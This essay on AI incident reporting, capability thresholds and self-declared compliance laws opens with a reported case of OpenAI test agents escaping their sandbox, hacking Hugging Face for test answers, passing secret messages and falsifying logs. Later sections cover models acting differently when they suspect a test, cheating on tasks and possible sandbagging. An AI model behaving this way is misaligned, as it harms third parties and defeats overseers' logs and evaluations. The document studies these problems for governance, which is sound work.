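In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) call this the first known autonomous attack by systems not yet available to the public in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The case is useful to follow alongside *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a July workshop paper on what is missing between an incident and the lessons people draw from it.

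Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI did so on 21 July, though OpenAI later acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an AI incident are often spread across several companies, none of which sees them all. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, though older high-risk industries collect them routinely.

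It is hard to tell how often companies catch their own AI failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 public incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. But a study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people had reported 38% of incidents and automated monitors had caught the rest. The results differ largely because the cloud study counted faults inside a company's operations, whereas failures that a company fixes quietly seldom reach a public database. The 5% figure is therefore probably too low for AI failures in general.

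Next, someone has to decide whether the event qualifies for a report. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

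A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That judgement may have come too early. Later in August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that deception occurred. The catastrophic-risk condition is still hard to satisfy, because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't judge such conditions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. California's own expert group had expected "adverse events" to be difficult to define, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

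If the hack had qualified, California would have required OpenAI to report only four things: the date, the reason it qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public learned much more from voluntary disclosures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference how the agents had worked together through message boards. The outside investigators had access on OpenAI's terms: they could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Sidhu and colleagues argue that report forms differ because there is no agreement on what reports are for. California's four fields may be enough to flag a case, but they are not enough to work out its cause.

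An editor or official then has to classify the incident. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, so the hack could be filed under its cause, a badly secured test environment, or its harm, damage to another company. Sidhu and colleagues think several schemes can usefully coexist. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole of the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, so a count by category leaves out unlabelled records. Categories also go out of date, and a scheme based on the techniques of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other".

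Removing duplicates requires a rule for what counts as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. These could be one incident, two or hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved problems how to count a recurring failure and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. California's form, like New York's, has no field for the model's name, so an official with two reports might not be able to tell whether the same model caused both incidents.

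To analyse the cause, investigators need to know how the developer trained the agent, which tools it had and how it understood its task. Much of that evidence comes from activity logs, which the agents in this case had partly falsified. Researchers also study many incidents together to find patterns. Forecasting incidents from past ones is an established practice in aviation and epidemiology but has hardly begun for AI.

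The hack led OpenAI to call for a stronger California law, the governor to order new safety rules in September (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and the attorney general to sue the company in November (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). But the state's incident register seems to have played no part in these responses. On the official's reading of the law, OpenAI could have told the state nothing, and if Hugging Face had also kept quiet, California might never have known about the hack.

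### Deadlines, and what companies have filed

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| EU, Article 73 | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to property | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
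| New York, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement of other high-risk duties, but this one, like the duty to register, does not seem to have been postponed. It has therefore probably applied since 2 August 2026, but it can have little effect before December 2027.

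The guidelines were also late. The Act required them by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft reporting forms identify a product partly by its number in the EU database, and no product can have one until the database opens.

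Under Article 55, providers of the largest general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. This duty already applies, but according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The companies may have reported some of them, or may have concluded that they weren't "serious" in the legal sense, but the reports had not given the Commission a reliable count.

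In California, developers and members of the public can file incident reports through an online portal, which the state's emergency office, Cal OES, describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain these reports through records requests and that the legislators who receive them may get redacted copies. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027.

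That summary may not reveal much. Only a few companies train frontier models, so even a brief description of an incident could identify the developer. If the total is zero, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definition was too narrow, or companies failed to file. Mission Local quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant Assembly committee, as saying in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

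Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of a formal report for 83% of the incidents in their sample to which they thought Article 73 relevant. But they searched press accounts for keywords, and official reports are usually confidential. Their incidents also date from 2020 onwards, mostly before the duty to report existed. The figure shows how little the public can see, but it is almost no evidence of whether companies obey the law.

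### Three public collections

Three large public collections try to cover AI incidents of every kind. Editors run two of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs the third, relying mainly on software that finds news articles and groups those about the same event.

| Collection | Source of entries | What counts as an incident | Size |
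|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, mostly of press reports, which editors review | Alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated | 1,365 incidents in a snapshot used by Mumtaz and colleagues |
| OECD monitor | News articles that software collects | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, including violations of rights | More than 10,000 incidents and hazards |
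| AIAAIC | Press reports and public submissions | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or may cause harm | Well over 1,000 entries |

The Hugging Face hack would probably qualify for all three, though it didn't have to be reported to California. If the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers but failed to get in, AIID could still have recorded the event as near-harm, but under the OECD's definition it would have been at most a hazard. AIAAIC's definition covers only events that become public, so it excludes any failure that a company hides.

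The OECD's total is several times larger than AIID's, but its list isn't necessarily that much more complete. Software can read far more articles than volunteers, but it can also split one event into two entries or include a story that an editor would reject. All three collections depend heavily on the press, so they are probably weakest in places where few journalists cover technology and on harms that make dull stories, such as a faulty benefits calculation that costs thousands of people a small sum each.

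### Why press counts can't give rates

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AIID incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could reflect more dangerous AI or wider use. ChatGPT alone grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. Dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in ChatGPT users (1.56 / 3) would suggest that incidents per user fell by almost half.

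Neither conclusion is sound. The 233 incidents include fake videos and self-driving cars as well as chatbots, and the number also depends on how interested journalists were in AI that year. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how much people used each kind of system:

incident rate = incidents ÷ amount of use

Press counts of incidents can mislead because they don't account for how much each tool is used. In a hypothetical case, hiring tool A has ranked 10 million applicants and has ten known incidents, while tool B has ranked 100,000 and has two. B's rate is 20 incidents per million applicants and A's is 1, even though A has five times as many incidents in the press count.

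The right measure of use varies. It might be the number of applicants a hiring tool screens, the miles a car drives, or, for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, the number of medical questions it answers. Companies often have these figures, but no public register collects them. The EU's planned database won't help much, because its entries won't include how often people use each product.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

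Even without rates, researchers can try to estimate how many incidents the lists have missed, by comparing two lists as an inspector might to check a register of products. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear on both:

total ≈ 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the lists contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 are missing from both. Chance alone could move the estimate by about 80 in either direction.

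The method, called capture-recapture, assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and the press covered 500 of them. If each list is a random selection from those 500, the expected overlap is still 60 and the estimate is still 500. That estimate includes only the incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 500.

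If both lists also favour famous cases, they overlap more and the estimate falls further. With 100 incidents in common instead of 60, the estimate would be 300, of which the lists would already contain 250.

Poor matching raises the estimate instead. If researchers fail to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the apparent overlap is 40 and the estimate rises to 750. Different definitions can also inflate it, since an event that only one list accepts, such as a near miss, can never appear on both. Researchers should therefore remove such events first. A second list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or hospital records, would help more than another collection of news stories.

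### Crash reports for automated driving

The United States already has a compulsory incident register for one kind of AI. In June 2021 its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driverless vehicles or driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the car handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

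The first figures, published in June 2022, listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank manufacturers, partly because companies did not have to report how many miles people drove with the systems on. Companies with better monitoring also looked worse because they detected more of their crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained.

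Researchers have also complained about duplicates and missing details. A manufacturer and an operator might both report the same crash, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description as confidential business information. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

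Some companies also omit facts from their incident reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. Video from the car showed what had happened, but few other kinds of AI incident leave such clear evidence.

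NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason to report it is that the car was towed, and they must report minor driverless crashes only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. This reduces paperwork about small accidents, but it makes figures from before and after the change hard to compare, because a fall in reports might only reflect the new rules.

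The register is much more useful when a company also publishes its mileage, because readers can then calculate a crash rate. Waymo's researchers studied the company's first 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes. The company also released its mileage voluntarily, and one with a worse record would have less reason to do so.

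### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after misunderstanding the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses. Many pilots didn't trust it, because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

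NASA's analysts read each report and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the pilot as a receipt. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It warns the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards and publishes many reports with identifying details removed.

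AI reporting laws do not separate the handling of incident reports from enforcement. California's attorney general can both handle the reports and sue the companies that file them, so a developer unsure whether an event must be reported has a reason not to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and includes who receives reports and whether reporters stay anonymous among seven basic design choices.

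NASA's approach would probably work better for AI companies' employees than for the companies. An engineer who reported a near miss could remain anonymous among thousands of others, but a description of a frontier developer's accident might immediately identify the company. Legal protection would matter more to the companies than anonymity, but a careless company might report an incident just to escape a fine. The aviation rules limit this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations from protection.

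NASA receives 100,000 reports a year but can't use them to calculate how often a problem happens, because pilots choose whether to report. It treats the number of reports of a problem as a minimum. Aviation accident rates come from a separate system, in which operators must report accidents to federal investigators and the FAA estimates how many hours aircraft fly.

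## Capability thresholds without an agreed measuring standard

A capability threshold should take effect before something goes wrong, whereas incident reports come afterward. The threshold requires a developer to add safeguards once a model becomes able to do serious harm, even if nobody has misused it yet. Training compute is only a proxy for that ability.

### Harm, test, score and safeguard

A complete threshold has four parts: a defined harm, a test that tracks it, a score that sets the limit, and a safeguard that applies when a model crosses it. Drink-driving law has all four. The harm is road deaths, the test measures alcohol, the limit in most American states is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, and a driver above it can lose their licence. Two calibrated machines will give nearly the same reading, even though two police officers may disagree about whether the driver seems drunk.

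California's frontier AI law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could contribute to such a catastrophe, and explain how it assesses them. The developer chooses the test, the score and the safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes this as a deliberate choice. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and relies on government bodies to verify their claims.

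The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. Signatories also leave a safety margin, estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, a signatory may use other criteria.

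The Code improves on California's law by requiring measurable tiers. But it doesn't specify the test or the score, so two companies could both comply with tiers that nobody can compare.

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. The table shows the lower of each company's main levels, taken from Anthropic's February 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy.

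| Company | Who receives the help | How much help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to help "significantly" | They make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices with some relevant training | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021 | They create a known biological or chemical threat |
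| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough to increase the expected harm in set scenarios | Additional harm at "severe scale" |

The companies worry about much the same thing, but none of their wordings specifies a score. OpenAI does set a baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a tester can compare a group given the model with a group given only those tools. OpenAI does not say how large the difference between the groups must be to count as "meaningful".

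Whether a model meets Google DeepMind's threshold, as worded, depends on how many people will try to build a weapon, which no test of the model can measure. A laboratory can estimate how much the model changes each person's chance of success. Suppose it raises a novice's chance from 0.01% to 0.02%. If ten people try, that adds 0.001 expected attacks, and if 10,000 try, it adds one.

Anthropic has run the kind of trial that its policy's wording seems to call for. In the trial, whose results it published in May 2025, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Volunteers with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, about 1.7 times as high, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with its ordinary safeguards and Opus 4 with stricter ones, because it could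 not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The policy gives no number for "significantly", and the trial was only one of several tests behind the decision, so these results don't establish that the cutoff lies between 1.7 and 2.5.

### What the best cyber test can settle

Testers can't let volunteers build a pathogen, so they grade plans and answers instead. Hacking is much easier to test because a model can attack a simulated network without harming anyone. A threshold for cyberattacks should therefore be the easiest for a developer to turn into a score.

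OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical", covers two kinds of model. The first can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It cited internal evaluations and expert opinion but gave no score.

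The announcement still led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, begin monitoring the model's activity during training and testing, and train it to resist misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So a company can act on a threshold without a score if it treats its own doubt as a reason for caution, but nobody outside OpenAI could have told whether it should have acted a month earlier.

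In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a later outside test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, and its security was much stronger. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

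| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its networks. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are "Critical". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reservations: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

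This is strong evidence for the part of OpenAI's definition about attacking a hardened target from start to finish. It is weaker evidence for the part about "many" real systems, because Zero Energy is one simulated network. Irregular, a private testing company, came closer to testing that part by giving GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware to attack. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones, the hardest level.

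The phrase "many hardened systems" doesn't settle whether the model meets the threshold. A strict reader could conclude from Irregular's results that it falls short, but the 39% could be used to argue that it qualifies. The scores also raise doubts about the difficulty scale, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose with difficulty, from 14% on easy challenges to 15% on medium and 17% on hard. The labels may reflect what human hackers find difficult, or each group may contain too few challenges to give a stable figure. Either way, a legal threshold of "half of the medium challenges" would make little sense.

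### How quickly the tests wear out

In April 2026 AISI's main network test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Eight months later, models had beaten its much harder successor, Zero Energy, in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

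When every model passes a test, success rates can no longer rank them. Time and cost still separate the two Astra models and matter to an attacker, so a standard could record them too. Recording them would leave a more basic problem, because a hard test gives a developer some evidence that a model is below a dangerous level only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the developer can't show how far above the test it is. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes this argument about tests in general.

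METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had this problem when measuring software work. It has people and models attempt the same tasks, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes about half the time. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had too few long tasks, and had guessed many of their human completion times instead of measuring them. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, METR could not have determined whether the model exceeded it.

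METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. They also found that capabilities become harder to measure as models improve.

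*We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that two paid human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly rate, the same number of attempts at 270-hour tasks would cost more than $8 million, and models might master the tasks soon after people finished them.

Tests of open-ended work leave models more room to improve than coding tests do, but the scores depend on human judges, who may disagree. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in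 programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A threshold based only on tests in those fields could overstate what a model can do elsewhere.

### Models that suspect a test

A score is also less reliable if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in tests of whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves as its developer intends, the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases.

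The figure shows that the thought occurred, but not that it changed anything. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect when it examined the model's internal activity during audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts, investigators linked the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made. For Anthropic's earlier models, the share ranged from 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

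In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

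All of this concerns how models tend to behave, while a capability threshold depends on what they can do. The equivalent danger is that a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. Both checks could become part of a standard, but the checklist is another self-declaration. The review needs reasoning that a reviewer can read and trust, and AISI finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

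### What a shared reference would contain

A shared measuring standard would need secure tests, a fixed way of running them, human results for comparison, and a record of how each model version performed.

Developers must not see the tasks in advance, or they could train their models on them, and keeping the tasks secret is expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a cyber test built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. According to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), its chief executive told Axios that the company would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty such tasks would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. The tasks may also stay secret for only one use, because a tester who runs them on a model hosted by its developer sends them to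 the developer's servers.

Fifty tasks may be too few. Suppose a law set the threshold at 20% of tasks solved. With 50 tasks, a model whose true success rate is exactly 20% would usually score between 9% and 31%, so two honest testers could reach opposite legal conclusions. With 500 tasks, the range narrows to about 16% to 24%, but testing costs ten times as much. It would be cheaper to add a safety margin by requiring safeguards at a score somewhat below the one where lawmakers want protection to begin.

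The testing procedure can change a score as much as the model does. When AISI estimated how quickly cyber skills were improving, it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model may solve more tasks with a larger budget. The number of attempts matters too. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). A rule that requires safeguards at 50% would therefore cover the model if the score counts the best of ten attempts, but not if it counts single attempts. The procedure should also specify which tools the model has and whether its safeguards are on. Tests with safeguards off measure the model's abilities, while tests with them on come closer to measuring the risk that an ordinary user poses.

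A measuring standard needs rules for containment. During the UK AISI's own cyber testing, models broke into real systems. The institute then announced live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and a review of how it prompts models, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Scores from before and after such changes may not be comparable, because a model without internet access has fewer tools.

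Finally, someone has to keep a record of results for each model version, since testers often see a model before its release, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The record should also show what the tester could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and explain how far they depended on the redacted evidence, but outsiders could not check them.

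Several organisations are building parts of a shared measuring standard. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, released some of its testing software for anyone to use, and agreed to cooperate with Germany and Australia. METR supplies the best-known comparisons between AI and human performance. Anthropic has been developing a common measure of attempts to bypass safeguards with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. A classified standard would keep the test tasks from leaking, but researchers, foreign regulators and the public could not apply it.

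These efforts don't yet form a standard, because nobody can require companies to use the same tests in the same way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* calls for evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence, and for capability thresholds set in advance for the most serious risks.

### The case for loose wording

Defenders of broad thresholds can point to how quickly tests have gone out of date. A legislature that had written The Last Ones into law in April 2026 would have had an obsolete standard by December. Companies could also train their models for a published score. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that its AI agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could instead train its model to fail the test while keeping most of the underlying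 skill. Words like "significantly" let experts consider all the evidence, including evidence of dangers that nobody has built a test for.

Nobody outside the company can apply such a threshold. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. But if the developer has promised safeguards once a model helps novices "significantly", and then concludes that a 2.5-fold improvement isn't significant, a prosecutor has little evidence of a breach to show a court. Broad wording also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that cannot rule out a danger slows its own work, while a more optimistic competitor with the same evidence carries on.

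Legislators could specify the harm and the safeguards in the law, and let an authority name the current test and score and replace both as they become outdated. Drink-driving law is similar in that the legal limit can stay the same for decades while officials approve new testing machines. But for AI, the score would have to change with the test, which would give the authority more power and companies more to dispute.

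The law would also need a rule for the months when no good test exists. It could require the safeguards unless the developer can show that its model falls below the threshold, which is roughly how OpenAI treated Astra in August. Developers would then have to add expensive safeguards to some harmless models because the testers were slow. That seems reasonable when the risk is weapons of mass destruction, but it is harder to justify for lesser harms.

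The authority would also need time with the model. Some testers told Axios in July that companies now give them days instead of weeks to test a model before release, often with a cap on how much they can use it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". The European Commission can demand access, but its small evaluation team could not easily build a test like Zero Energy every five months.

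## How companies avoid rules that rest on missing or self-declared records

A company that decides for itself whether a rule covers it can also decide to say nothing. Leaving reputation and conscience aside for a moment, silence pays whenever the fine is small or the company is unlikely to get caught. With reputation included, a firm gains by not filing when:

cost of filing and complying > chance of detection × (penalty + reputational loss)

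An official with an independent list can compare it with the filings and find the missing names in an afternoon. Without one, she has to wait for a complaint or a news story, so the chance of detection is low and even a large penalty may not deter anyone.

### The sums under New York's RAISE Act

Suppose complying with the RAISE Act would cost a large frontier developer $3 million a year (an invented figure for staff, outside evaluators and its share of the state's costs). If it doesn't register, it risks the $1,000 daily penalty. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, the attorney general can also sue over violations such as failing to publish or send a required document, for up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. In a year unregistered, the developer might omit its safety framework, one transparency report and four quarterly risk summaries.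 If a court counted these as six violations, the maximum fine for them would be $16 million ($1 million + 5 × $3 million).

| What the developer loses if caught after a year | Total | Chance of detection at which filing becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalties only | $0.365 million | None: hiding is always cheaper |
| Daily penalties and one violation | $1.365 million | None: hiding is always cheaper |
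| Daily penalties and six violations | $16.365 million | 18% |
| The same, plus $100 million in lost business | $116.365 million | 2.6% |

The Act doesn't explain how to count missing documents, and it ties the size of each fine to the severity of the violation, so the third row is a maximum. The Act bars unregistered large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. Losing that market would probably cost more than any of these fines, but the Act's only penalties are monetary.

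A famous AI company that fails to file is almost certain to be caught, because everyone knows what it builds and the state will publish the names of companies that have filed. Less visible companies are more likely not to file. A trading firm with large revenues could train a big general-purpose model for its own staff, and outsiders would have little reason to suspect it. The attorney general's new AI unit may make such a firm easier to find. But Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) describes the unit's job as protecting residents' safety and privacy from AI harms, so searching for unregistered developers will be at most part of its work.

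### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The state's registration deadline is still weeks away, but New York City has several years of experience with a law that relies on companies to identify themselves. Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023 after two delays, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

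The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but under federal discrimination law a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign. An employer that posts a bad result may therefore be giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it in a lawsuit.

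New York City has no list of employers that use AI hiring tools and no central collection of audits. Each employer judges for itself whether the city's AI hiring law applies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Suppose two companies buy the same ranking software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview 30%, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, and a job applicant can't see the weights.

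In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), counted 18 employers with posted audits and 13 with posted notices. Eleven employers had posted both.

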